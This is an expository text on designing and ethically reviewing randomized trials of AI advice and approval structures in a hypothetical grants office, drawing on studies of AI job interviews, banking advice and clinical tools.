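Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review dealt with adaptation, and two used a stepped wedge. The median trial had 28 decisions per person, which leaves little time for habits to form. An AI tool first extracted the data, and Wang had to correct its answer on whether a trial dealt with adaptation in 36 cases, so the count of 51 depends on judgement.

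One reason for the neglect may be the sample size required. With 15 caseworkers in each of the four groups and 60 applications each in the final month, every difference in the example has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The office would need about 38 caseworkers in each group to detect the immediate effect of 4 points reliably, and about 300 to detect the habituation effect of 1.4 points. Adjusting for earlier error rates would reduce these numbers, but 15 caseworkers per group would still be too few.

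The full double wedge, with a separate date each month, divides people into even smaller groups. A five-month trial needs at least ten groups. Wang and Baiocchi derive the split that minimizes the worst-case total error across all four effects. For 60 caseworkers over five months, their formula assigns about 9 to no assistance and 7 or 8 to permanent assistance. About 25 gain assistance during the trial and 18 lose it. By the last month, only the 16 or so who never switched can contribute to the estimate of the global effect.

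In the simulations where people gradually agreed with the AI more, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising decisions only when the trial was large. It needed about 175 decision-makers when people adapted strongly and about 3,700 when they adapted weakly. When people instead grew tired of the AI's mistakes, it needed more than 5,800 even with strong adaptation. Randomising decisions can't separate the other three effects without further assumptions, so an agency worried about lost skill may still need the double wedge. An office of 60 is too small to run a double wedge alone and would have to run one with other offices.

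### Comparing three structures over time

The office also wants to compare advice with AI approval. One way is to run two stepped wedges side by side, with 10 caseworkers in each of six groups:

| Caseworkers | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Unaided | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| 10 | Unaided | Unaided | Advice | Advice |
| 10 | Unaided | Unaided | Unaided | Advice |
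| 10 | Unaided | AI approval | AI approval | AI approval |
| 10 | Unaided | Unaided | AI approval | AI approval |
| 10 | Unaided | Unaided | Unaided | AI approval |

In every month after the first, as many caseworkers use AI advice as use AI approval, and both groups have done so for the same length of time. The office can therefore compare those two structures directly, and neither a clearer form nor the time people need to learn will favour one over the other. Comparing either one with unaided work still has all the weaknesses of an ordinary stepped wedge. The problem of unequal weights also remains, as *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) shows for side-by-side wedges and for designs in which some groups get both interventions.

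The alternative is a crossover design, in which every caseworker works under all three structures in a random order. There are six possible orders, so 10 caseworkers could follow each one, spending two months on each structure. This design is efficient because it compares each caseworker with themselves. It is also common, and 65 of the 189 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review that randomised people used it.

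The difficulty is carry-over, the effect of one period on the next. The accuracy figures from the double wedge illustrate this for a crossover with only unaided work and advice. Half of the caseworkers work unaided first and get 88 percent of decisions right. The other half work unaided after using advice and get 86 percent right, so unaided work averages 87 percent. Accuracy with advice is 90.6 percent, so the crossover shows a benefit of 3.6 points when the true global effect is 2.6.

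Leaving a gap between periods, or ignoring the first few weeks of each, helps if habits fade in that time, but it won't help with knowledge that people retain. A caseworker who has learned from the AI's objections that she keeps overlooking the savings rule will probably remember the rule after the AI is gone. Some carry-over is almost immediate. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that agents who had AI help at the beginning of a chat also responded faster later in the chat, after they had stopped using it.

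The first two months of a crossover are free of carry-over because nobody has switched yet. The office can analyse them as a parallel trial and check whether the result resembles that of the whole crossover, but with 20 caseworkers per structure, this check would reveal only a large discrepancy. If the office expects caseworkers to change as they use a structure, the two wedges are the safer choice. A crossover makes more sense for small changes to the display, such as whether the AI's reasons appear above or below its recommendation, because their effects are less likely to carry over.

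### When the AI changes during the trial

All of these designs become harder to interpret if the supplier updates the AI halfway through. Suppose that advice prevents 2 errors per 100 applications until an update at the start of month 4, and 4 afterwards. In the first stepped wedge, the benefit in each month would be:

| Caseworkers | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
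| Second 15 | – | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Third 15 | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth 15 | – | – | – | 4 |

If the office averages these figures by how long caseworkers have had advice, the benefit is 3 in the first month with advice, 3.3 in the second, and 4 in the third and fourth. This increase makes it look as if caseworkers learn to use the AI, even though no learning has taken place.

An update on a fixed date makes the effect vary with calendar time, whereas learning makes it vary with exposure time. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, found that using the wrong time scale in the analysis can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. The simple model with one constant δ, which does badly when people learn, was relatively robust when the effect varied with calendar time. An office therefore has to know which kind of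 change it faces before it chooses an analysis.

The simplest solution is to freeze the AI by agreeing with the supplier to keep one version available until the trial ends. The office must also freeze the instructions it gives the AI and turn off any memory of past conversations. For their methods, Wang and Baiocchi assume an algorithm that stays fixed and is the same for every user, and they point out that large language models can break this assumption by adapting to each user. The drawback is that by the end of a long trial, the office may no longer want to use the version it tested, even if the evidence about it is excellent.

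If the office can't freeze the AI, it should record the version, instructions and date for every recommendation. It can then compare caseworkers who had equal experience but different versions. In the example, the benefit in the first month with advice was 2 for the second group and 4 for the third, and the difference reflects the update. In a similar comparison, the customer support study found that agents who joined later, and so received a more recently updated assistant, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined earlier.

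The office should also run the old and new versions of the AI on the same few hundred past files. If both versions give the same recommendation on 98 percent of the files, the update can change few decisions directly, although a more persuasive explanation could still change how often caseworkers follow the AI. If the recommendations differ on 15 percent, the office should treat the new version as a new arm.

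A third option is to test the structures across versions. The office would randomly assign each application both a structure and one of two versions of the AI, and check whether the same structure does best with both. A better AI leaves its checker less to add, so an update could make a helpful approval step harmful. Detecting a difference in a structure's advantage between two versions takes about four times as many applications as detecting an advantage of the same size as that difference. The invented office can't run such a large trial for every update, but it can check each new version's accuracy on past files and repeat the trial when the accuracy has changed enough to put the choice of structure in doubt.

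## Feedback from the people the decisions affect

Two structures can lead to the same grant decisions but very different experiences for applicants. Suppose the applicant with the broken cooker gets her £400 under both unaided work and human approval. Under unaided work, a caseworker phones her on the second day, hears about the brother's £900 and pays the grant. Under human approval, the office writes to her twice for the same bank statement, and the money arrives three weeks later. A panel grading the two files would mark both decisions as correct, so the office has to ask her to learn what those three weeks were like.

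| What an applicant can report | What the office could ask | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone heard her | Was there anything important that you couldn't tell us? | Only what someone wrote down |
| Whether she understood the reasons | Why did we make this decision? | A copy of the letter |
| Whether she could correct an error | Did we have anything wrong, and could you get it changed? | Only the corrections that succeeded |
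| What applying cost her | How many calls, journeys and repeated documents did it take, and how did you manage while you waited? | The dates of the office's own steps |

Someone can find a letter clear and still misunderstand it, so the second question is about the reason itself. The office can compare the person's answer with the actual reason.

Research on hiring uses a similar list. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, summarises organisational-justice theory as saying that applicants judge a selection procedure partly by its relevance to the job, their opportunity to perform, its consistency, the explanation they receive and whether people treat them with respect. Applicants can report on most of these, but an applicant who sees only her own case can't tell whether the office treats similar cases alike, so the office has to check consistency from its files.

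### Separating the result from the procedure

People who get the money tend to think better of how the office treated them. In the earlier example, a caseworker deciding alone granted 760 of 1,000 applications, but only 656 were granted when the AI also had to accept. Suppose that under either structure, 90 percent of successful applicants and 40 percent of refused ones call the procedure fair. The share of all applicants who call it fair then falls from 78 to 73 percent, purely because requiring both approvals leads to more refusals.

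If the office surveyed only successful applicants, it would find 90 percent under both structures, even if the double check made refusals much harder to understand, because refused applicants would not be in the survey. The office therefore has to sample successful applicants, refused applicants and people who gave up before a decision in every arm. If it samples extra refused applicants to get enough answers, it has to weight their answers back to their real share of all applicants.

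Random assignment doesn't make the refused applicants in one arm comparable with those in the other, because the arms can differ in whom they refuse. Under the double check, 152 of the 344 refused applicants were eligible (44 percent), compared with 80 of 240 (33 percent) with a caseworker alone. More of the people refused under the double check therefore had a good reason to feel badly treated. The main comparison should include everyone assigned to each arm, and the breakdown by result can help to explain it.

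Satisfaction ratings can also fail to reflect differences in quality. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues surveyed 826 patients and found the same median satisfaction in both arms, although experts rated the two arms' notes differently.

### Who answers a survey

Random sampling doesn't help much if the people who answer differ between arms. Suppose the invented office surveys 1,000 refused applicants from each of two arms, and half in each arm think the procedure was fair. In the unaided arm, 30 percent reply whichever opinion they hold, so the survey correctly shows 50 percent. In the human approval arm, 30 percent of the applicants who think the procedure was fair reply, but only 15 percent of those who feel badly treated do, because they are tired of hearing from the office. The office receives 150 favourable answers and 75 unfavourable ones, and wrongly concludes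 that 67 percent think human approval is fair.

A small sample that the office follows up persistently is usually better than a large one that it emails once. If interviewers phone 300 people per arm until 240 have answered, an arm's result can vary by at most 20 percentage points depending on how the other 60 would have answered. With a response rate of 14 percent, it can vary by up to 86 points. The interviewers should come from outside the office and not know which arm they are calling, and applicants should know that their answers can't affect their case.

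### Job interviews with an AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports feedback from a much larger experiment at a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the experiment randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications, about 60 percent to a phone interview with an AI, 20 percent to an interview with a human recruiter, and 20 percent to a choice between the two. The AI identified itself at the start of the call. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to offer the job, and applicants knew this.

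Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer received offers 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 8.7 percent for those assigned to a recruiter. They were also more likely to start the job and stay for a month. The AI covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for recruiters. But applicants asked the AI fewer questions, so covering more topics did not necessarily give them more chance to raise what mattered to them.

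The company sent a survey to 19,200 applicants, and 2,764 (14 percent) completed it. Respondents rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair but found the AI less natural. In the AI arm, 3.3 percent said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0 percent in the human arm (*p* = 0.02).

That last result deserves some caution. It rests on 84 people who reported discrimination. The percentages also imply about 1,880 answers from the AI arm and 370 from the human arm, a ratio of five to one, although the AI arm had only three times as many applications. Perhaps the company invited people at different rates, or perhaps applicants who had spoken to the AI were more willing to answer. If willingness differed, the survey may have the same problem as the invented one. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.)

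Jabarian and Henkel randomly varied whether applicants received the survey invitation straight after the interview or after the hiring decision, to check whether they were giving flattering answers in the hope of a job. They found no significant difference. A grants office could usefully copy this method to measure how much a refusal changes people's opinion of the procedure.

### What people choose and what serves them

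Of the applicants who chose between the AI and a recruiter, 78 percent picked the AI. This suggests that they didn't mind talking to one, but its immediate availability may also have influenced them, since a recruiter had to find a time. Applicants who didn't choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked before asking them to decide. Five percent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI.

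People may also choose one option but rate another more highly after experiencing it. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, describes four studies in which people could receive an empathetic reply from a person or from ChatGPT. They chose the person 57 to 62 percent of the time, but rated the AI's replies as more empathetic. To learn which structure applicants find better, an office has to assign each applicant to one and then ask about their experience.

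Offering a choice can harm some people. Applicants who picked the AI interviewer had lower test scores on average, so an employer could infer ability from the choice. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a model based on the same experiment shows that weaker applicants then end up worse off than if their interviewer had been assigned at random. In the grants office, a caseworker might suspect that someone who refuses an AI check has something to hide, so if the office offers that choice, the caseworker shouldn't see what the person chose.

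### How complaints can fall while wrong refusals rise

Complaints and appeals cost nothing extra to collect, and each one comes with details the office can investigate. But they can be badly misleading as a measure of which arm decides better. The next table combines the wrong refusals from the earlier double-check example with invented appeal rates. Under unaided work, caseworkers phone people to explain refusals and mention the right to appeal. Under the double check, applicants get a letter saying that a computer and a staff member have both examined their case, and many conclude that an appeal would be pointless.

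| Per 1,000 applications (invented) | Unaided work | Caseworker and AI must both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 80 | 152 |
| Appeals against them | 24 (30 percent) | 15 (10 percent) |
| Correct refusals | 160 | 192 |
| Appeals against them | 16 (10 percent) | 10 (5 percent) |
| All appeals | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody corrects | 56 | 137 |

Appeals fall by more than a third while wrong refusals nearly double, so neither the number of appeals nor their success rate shows the problem. If every justified appeal succeeds, the success rate is 60 percent in both arms.

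The number of appeals also depends on how able people are to make them. An appeal takes time, confidence with forms and perhaps a day's lost pay. Suppose half of wrongly refused applicants appeal if a charity helps them, and only a tenth do so otherwise. Suppose also that each arm makes 80 wrong refusals. If the first arm's are split equally between people with and without help, it will receive 24 justified appeals. If 70 of the second arm's fall on people without help, it will receive only 12. An office that judged the arms by justified appeals would prefer the second, even though it made just as many mistakes and more of them affected people who were less able to appeal.

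Random audits, like those in the earlier sample-size example, avoid both problems because they don't depend on anyone appealing. If the office also corrects the wrong refusals it finds, some people who would never have appealed get their money. Appeals are still useful as warnings, since even one can show that the AI misreads a type of bank statement.

### Later behaviour and long interviews

The office can count how many applicants afterwards withdraw, ring the helpline, send a document again or reapply within three months. These counts include people who wouldn't fill in a survey, but most of the counts have more than one explanation. Fewer repeat applications might mean that the first decision solved the problem, or that people have given up on the office.

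Some behaviour can be observed only among applicants who receive job offers. Those interviewed by the AI accepted 92.1 percent of offers and those interviewed by recruiters accepted 93.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabarian and Henkel take this as a sign that the AI didn't put people off. It is reasonable evidence about people who received offers, but it excludes those who ended the call when they heard an AI.

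Long interviews with 30 or 40 applicants can explain such patterns, though that is too few people to compare arms. An interviewer might discover that people enter money they hold for relatives as savings because the form asks for the total in their account. No survey would include a question about this unless someone had already thought of it. The office should therefore hold some interviews before the trial. It should choose people at random from successful, refused and withdrawn applicants, because volunteers may have unusually strong opinions.

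### Letting applicants help to choose the outcomes

Applicants should also have a say before the trial, when the office chooses its outcomes and decides how heavily to weigh each kind of error. Managers may think first of accuracy and minutes per file, while an applicant who has lived without a cooker may care more about the wait, or about how often she has to send the same statement. The office can add these to its outcomes, and ask applicants how many extra days they would wait for a given fall in wrong refusals.

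The relative severity of the two errors matters even more. In the earlier example, the double check was worthwhile only if a wrong grant was more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Suppose managers, who answer to auditors, say a wrong grant is three times as bad, and a group of past applicants says it is half as bad. The managers should then favor the double check and the applicants should oppose it, even if they agree on every number in the trial. More data can't resolve this disagreement, so the office has to decide before the trial whose ratio it will use, and it should publish the result under both ratios.

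Applicants don't all want leniency. If the monthly budget is fixed, a wrong grant to one household takes money from another. The office should invite a random sample of past applicants, including those it refused, and pay them for their time. It could ask them concrete questions, such as whether refusing one eligible household is worse than paying three ineligible ones.

### Hiding the AI or telling people about it

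If applicants know that an AI helped to decide their case, their reactions become part of what the trial measures. Hiding the AI from them, as the Dane County trial was meant to do, removes those reactions and isolates its effect on the decisions. But a grants office that adopts AI can hardly keep it secret for years. Telling people measures the arrangement they would actually live under, including any loss of trust and any extra appeals. (Whether an office may hide the AI even for a few months is partly a question of consent.)

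In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe a field experiment with employees who received feedback on their performance. They found strong evidence that AI analysis made the feedback more useful (the deployment effect) and that employees became less productive when they learned the feedback came from AI (the disclosure effect).

*AI can help people feel heard* separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. AI-generated messages made recipients feel more heard than messages from people did, but recipients felt less heard if they learned that an AI had written the message (USC, 2024). The researchers sometimes told participants that a person had written an AI's message, or the reverse (Lennon, 2024, *People Feel More 'Heard' Talking to AI than Untrained Humans*). An office can't reasonably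 lie to people about a real grant, but it can learn most of what it needs by telling some recipients truthfully who wrote the reply and telling others nothing about it.

### Randomising disclosure separately

The invented office could randomly assign each application a structure and, with a second draw, decide whether the decision letter explains how the office used AI. This creates four groups, and nobody receives false information. Suppose the shares of applicants who call the procedure fair are as follows:

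| Structure | Letter doesn't mention AI | Letter explains whether the office used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | 70 percent | 72 percent |
| Advice | 74 percent | 66 percent |
| Effect of advice | +4 points | −6 points |

AI advice makes the procedure seem fairer to applicants who don't know about it, perhaps because it helps caseworkers write clearer reasons, but less fair to applicants who do. A trial that always hid the AI, or always disclosed it, would find only one of these effects. The office needs both results to learn that people like the advice itself but dislike the mention of AI, which might lead it to improve the letter instead of dropping the advice.

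For such a trial, the office would need about 2,000 answers in each group to detect the 4-point rise reliably, and about 930 to detect the 6-point fall.

If applicants learn about the AI only from the decision letter, the disclosure can affect their reactions and appeals but not the decision itself. If they learn about it before they apply, some may send more documents and others may not apply at all. The office should therefore test the timing it plans to use in practice. Caseworkers shouldn't know which letters will mention the AI, or they may take more care over those files.

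### Investment advice from a banker and an AI

The savings-bank experiment by Yang and colleagues varied who produced the advice and what customers knew about it. First, 27 bankers rated the risk of personal loans, saw an AI's ratings, and then made final recommendations. Customers at two German branches decided whether to invest in ten of the loans, both before and after receiving advice. The analysis included 130 customers, who had been randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group received the AI's own advice. The second received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI and had the final say. The third received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

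Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans where the two kinds of advice were identical, customers followed it 79 percent of the time with the banker and 68 percent without. Both kinds were right about seven of the ten loans, so the banker did not make the advice more accurate, but customers still earned more because they followed it more often.

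A later online experiment with 100 participants led Yang and colleagues to attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust rather than to a belief that a banker and an AI are more accurate together. They warn that this trust could harm customers if the AI is unreliable. In the grants office, a caseworker's name on a refusal might make people more willing to accept it, whether or not she had read the file. Appeals would then decrease for the same reason as in the invented example.

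Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of disclosure. Customers followed the banker's advice 5.4 points less often when they knew about the AI. The difference was not significant, but with 85 customers in the two groups, the interval runs from about 13 points less to 2 points more, so a considerable drop remains possible. The descriptions also differed in that the bank gave customers an accuracy figure for the AI but none for the banker. The researchers decided against adding a group that would receive the joint advice without hearing about the banker, because concealing the person who had the final say might be unethical.

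Neither this experiment nor the one on job interviews tested an approval structure. The bank's customers could ignore the advice, whereas a grant applicant can't ignore a refusal. At the recruitment company, the AI gathered information and people made all the decisions. So neither experiment shows how applicants react when an AI blocks a caseworker's decision to pay them, or when a caseworker releases a refusal that an AI drafted.

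*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies of a setup closer to human approval. Applicants rejected by an AI reacted more favourably to the organisation when a human manager then reviewed the rejection. An office that adds such a review should also count how many wrong refusals the reviewer overturns, because applicants might feel better about a review even if it never changed a decision.

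## Ethical review, consent and legal limits

Applicants can tell the office what a procedure was like only after going through it, but someone has to decide before the trial starts whether the office may randomly assign people to it.

### Who is exposed to risk

Applicants face the greatest risk in the invented grants office. A wrong refusal can leave a household unable to cook, a second reading of an application can delay the money, and an AI supplier may receive applicants' bank statements.

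Caseworkers face a different risk, because the trial records their mistakes. Suppose all 60 were equally good and got 12 percent of decisions wrong on average. With 256 audited applications each, the unluckiest would still probably have a measured error rate of about 17 percent. A manager who saw that figure might discipline that caseworker for a difference that was due to chance.

The study can also affect third parties, who are easy to overlook. The brother whose £900 appears on the applicant's statement did not apply for a grant, but the AI processes data about his payment too. If the monthly budget is fixed, extra grants in one arm also leave less money for everyone else.

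The main international guidance on trials that assign whole groups to arms is the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (2012), which a panel of 19 experts agreed on. An update is under way, and *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, a review from January 2026, described it as forthcoming. Under the 2012 version, a person is a research participant if researchers direct an intervention at them, deliberately change their surroundings, interact with them to collect data, or obtain identifiable private information about them.

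Caseworkers clearly meet this definition, but it is less clear whether applicants do. Patients whose doctor attends a training course as part of a study are not participants for that reason alone, because the doctor still has to act in their interests. However, patients are participants if a trial changes how their health service is delivered. AI advice resembles the training course, since a caseworker still decides, while an approval structure is closer to a change in the service. The distinction hardly matters in this office, because its auditors phone applicants and read their files, which makes the applicants participants in every arm.

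### Research or internal improvement

Whether the office must seek a review depends partly on whether its trial counts as research. In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge, meaning knowledge useful beyond the place that produced it. An office that tests two structures only to choose one for itself can argue that it is improving its service rather than doing research. If it runs the same test to advise other offices, it is doing research, even though it treats applicants the same way in both cases.

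The Ottawa Statement uses a similar but clearer definition of research. Work that aims solely to improve a local service generally falls outside that definition, but trials that randomly assign groups count as research even when they test a quality improvement.

Very similar studies can carry different labels. Agweyu and colleagues describe Penda's earlier study of AI Consult as quality improvement, although it also assigned clinicians at random. Their own trial of an almost identical tool had an independent safety board. Review bodies also differ on which studies need ethical approval. A Dutch medical ethics board waived the requirement for a stepped-wedge trial in which family doctors gained access to an online consultation platform, according to *Impact of an interdisciplinary digital consultation platform on general practitioner referrals*.

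A company that pays for its own experiment usually falls outside the Common Rule. Facebook did in 2012, when it altered the news feeds of nearly 690,000 users to test whether emotions spread between people. No federal rule required it to get their consent, but many people were angry when they found out, and the journal that published the results later added an expression of concern.

A company may want independent review because many journals require it and an outsider may notice a harm that the designers missed. The Ottawa Statement gives another reason, that researchers may have vested interests. A manager who has already bought the AI is poorly placed to judge whether applicants should bear its risks.

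### Is each arm acceptable, and is there real uncertainty?

A reviewer should first ask whether each arm meets current standards. The Ottawa Statement requires the new arrangement to be consistent with competent practice in its field, and forbids depriving people in the comparison arm of an effective programme that they would have had without the trial. Unaided work passes this test if it is how the office decides now. But if the office has used AI advice successfully for two years, an unaided arm deprives applicants of that benefit, and the office has to justify this.

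The second requirement is uncertainty, known in medicine as clinical equipoise. Random assignment is justified if the relevant community of experts is uncertain which arm is better. One manager's enthusiasm for AI or one caseworker's dislike of it doesn't change whether this condition is met.

Comparing AI advice with unaided work is easy to justify, because the pooled experiments can't predict which would do better in one office. Testing a rule that both the caseworker and the AI must accept an application is harder to defend, because in the earlier example the rule added more than two wrong refusals for every wrong grant it prevented. Few people who run hardship schemes would doubt that this does more harm than good, so the office should instead test a version where a second caseworker settles disagreements.

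The case is harder when a structure is cheaper but probably a little worse for applicants. The Ottawa Statement allows reviewers to consider costs and fairness as well as individual benefit, and acknowledges that the people who bear the risks may not be the ones who gain. The office might not know which structure is better overall but still know which one applicants would prefer. It should then tell the reviewer about the trade-off instead of calling the whole question uncertain.

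### Why people object to comparing acceptable policies

People may object to an experiment even if both arms are acceptable. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants to reduce infections can print safety steps on doctors' badges or hang them on posters. People often considered it appropriate to introduce either policy for everyone without testing it, but inappropriate to assign patients to the two at random. Relevant professionals reacted similarly.

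Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn's simpler explanation is that people judge an experiment by its worst arm. Suppose half of the caseworkers rate advice at 5 out of 5 and AI approval at 3, while the other half do the reverse. Each structure averages 4. If each person rates the trial by the arm they like less, the trial averages 3, even though nobody objects to experiments as such. In the researchers' studies of corporate experiments, participants found an experiment no less acceptable than its worst policy.

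Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues (2020) responded by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. Some still rated the experiment below the policy they liked least, which the averaging explanation cannot account for. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis then published *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023). Some people probably do object to experiments in themselves, but the number seems to depend heavily on the scenario.

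These surveys measure opinions, so they can't establish whether a trial is ethical. They suggest that the office should explain its uncertainty before it explains the lottery. The office can also point out that introducing an untested structure for everyone exposes more applicants to a possible mistake than a trial does.

### The dispute over stepped introduction

Supporters of stepped-wedge trials often argue that the design is fair because everyone eventually receives the new arrangement. Critics reply that this assumes the benefit the trial is supposed to establish. If the benefit is already known, the last group waits for the sake of the study, and if it isn't, the office has committed everyone to an unproven arrangement before seeing the results.

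The Ottawa Statement supports part of the criticism, since a promise of later access doesn't justify withholding an effective programme. The January 2026 review of stepped-wedge trials found that fewer than half justified their choice of design.

The amount of risk also depends on timing. Take the earlier five-month designs with 18,000 applications, and suppose that advice turns out to cause 2 extra errors per 100:

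| | Stepped wedge | Parallel trial |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors in the first month with advice | 18 | 36 |
| Extra errors over the whole trial | 180 | 144 |
| Caseworkers using advice at the end | All 60 | 30 |

The stepped wedge exposes fewer applicants at first and more later, so it is safer only if somebody reviews the results before each new group starts and is willing to cancel the next step. With that safeguard, the design is easy to defend where a shortage of trainers would make some caseworkers wait anyway.

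### Can the office ask for consent?

An American reviewer can approve research under the Common Rule without consent if it meets five conditions:

| Condition for a waiver | In the invented office |
|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Depends on how much risk an arm adds to what applicants face now |
| It could not practicably be carried out without the waiver | Fails if a question on the application form would do |
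| It could not practicably use data without identities, if it uses identifiable data | Holds for audits that need a phone call, but not for most of the analysis |
| The waiver does not harm people's rights and welfare | Holds if every applicant keeps the usual right to appeal |
| People receive further information afterwards, where appropriate | The office can explain the trial in the decision letter |

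(State and local agencies have a second route. The Common Rule also allows a waiver for studies of their public benefit programmes that could not practicably be carried out otherwise, with no requirement of minimal risk. A hardship-grant trial might qualify, but a legal waiver wouldn't make a dangerous arm acceptable.)

Under the Ottawa Statement, researchers seeking a waiver of consent must show that the study poses minimal risk and is not feasible without the waiver. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* adds that they should justify a waiver separately for each group of people involved, and that a trial's closeness to everyday practice is not a sufficient reason for one.

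A better reason to waive consent is that asking for it may change who takes part. *Optimizing pharmacologic treatment for neonatal opioid withdrawal syndrome (OPTimize NOW)*, a trial plan for newborns with opioid withdrawal, requests a waiver because consent might skew the sample towards families in more stable circumstances. Households in the worst trouble may likewise be the least likely to return a consent form to the grants office. But the office shouldn't assume this without first trying to get consent. In the Kenyan trial, where clinicians and patients gave written consent, only about 3 percent of eligible patients declined.

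Researchers can also tell people about a trial without asking each of them to sign a consent form. In *Benzodiazepine-Free Cardiac Anesthesia for Reduction of Postoperative Delirium*, hospitals alternated between two drug policies, and patients received a letter that let them opt out of having their data included. *Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults With Advanced Cancer* describes a stepped-wedge trial in which researchers notified patients with flyers in clinics. Unlike the letter, a flyer gives patients nothing to refuse. Under the Ottawa Statement, distributing information shows respect for people but doesn't count as consent.

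The grants office could seek a waiver of consent for assigning applications to arms, tell every applicant that it is comparing ways of deciding, and ask for consent before each survey or long interview. Giving every applicant the same information avoids telling only one arm about the AI, which would itself be a treatment.

### Consent when whole sites are assigned

If an agency assigns whole offices to trial arms, an applicant may be unable to avoid the structure her local office uses. Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues point out in *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* (2011) that refusing can then become meaningless. She might still be able to refuse to let researchers use her file, so consent to the structure and consent to data collection are separate questions.

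If the agency must randomize before it knows who will apply, the Ottawa Statement allows researchers to ask for consent afterwards. They must ask each person as soon as they have identified her and before any study procedure affects her. Asking after randomization can bias the results, because people may agree more readily in one arm than in the other. The Statement also rejects randomizing whole sites merely to avoid asking for consent.

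The head of an office can agree to enrol it in a trial but can't consent on behalf of the staff or applicants. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* cautions against confusing this agreement with individual consent, and recommends reporting who consented and to what. In *Strengthening Care for Children (SC4C)*, an Australian trial of a children's health service, practices signed an agreement before randomisation, individual doctors gave written consent, and researchers sought caregivers' consent separately. In the Houston stroke trial, by contrast, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had a waiver of patient consent.

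### Can a caseworker refuse without penalty?

An employer can normally tell its staff to use a new tool, so caseworkers may doubt that the trial is voluntary. The Ottawa Statement therefore recommends asking employees for consent without their managers present and not telling managers who agreed or declined. Researchers should also explain the career risks and keep performance data within the research team, unless they have to report a serious case to a licensing body.

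The second recommendation is difficult to follow in an office of 60, where everyone can see whose screen shows AI advice. The office can keep some caseworkers out of the trial for unrelated reasons, such as covering urgent cases, so that being outside it doesn't show that someone refused. It can also separate using the tool from taking part in the study, so that a caseworker who has to use the AI for her job can still refuse an interview, or refuse to have her decisions analysed under her name.

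The office should promise in writing that it will not use trial data in appraisals or redundancy decisions. Without that promise, caseworkers have a reason to agree with the AI whenever disagreement might look like a mistake, and the trial would measure their caution as well as the effect of the approval structure.

### Can the office reverse a decision?

The office should audit refusals first and within days, because it can pay the £400 late but can't undo the weeks an applicant spent without a cooker. Wrong grants can in principle be reversed, but reclaiming money that a poor household has already spent would make the applicant pay for the trial. The office should agree beforehand to write off wrong grants.

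Reversing a decision also requires somebody with the authority to do it. If auditors only record errors for the final analysis, the office will knowingly leave eligible households without money until the trial ends.

### Testing high-risk AI in the European Union

The invented office pays in pounds, so it is outside the EU, but the EU AI Act could apply if an agency in an EU country ran the same scheme. The Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the changes partly to late technical standards and national bodies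 that were not ready.

The rules on real-world testing were not delayed. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that the Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world tests outside the Act's supervised test environments, called sandboxes. The amendment's provisions extending real-world testing apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. One addition, *Article 60a*, lets member states allow tests of AI in certain regulated products, so it does not concern a grants office.

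As adopted in 2024, Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires the provider (the developer or supplier of the AI) to get the national market surveillance authority's approval for a test plan. In countries that accept silence as approval, the plan is approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. The provider must register the test, protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and have qualified people oversee it. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. People must be able to reverse or disregard the AI's output. After a serious incident, the provider must fix the problem at once, or suspend or end the test. An agency should check these terms against the current consolidated text before it files a plan.

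Article 61 sets out what people must be told before they consent, including the purpose and length of the test, how to have an output reversed, and their right to leave without giving a reason. Unlike under the Common Rule, there is no general waiver of consent for low-risk studies. The only exception is for law enforcement tests that would be impossible if consent were sought, and these must not harm the person.

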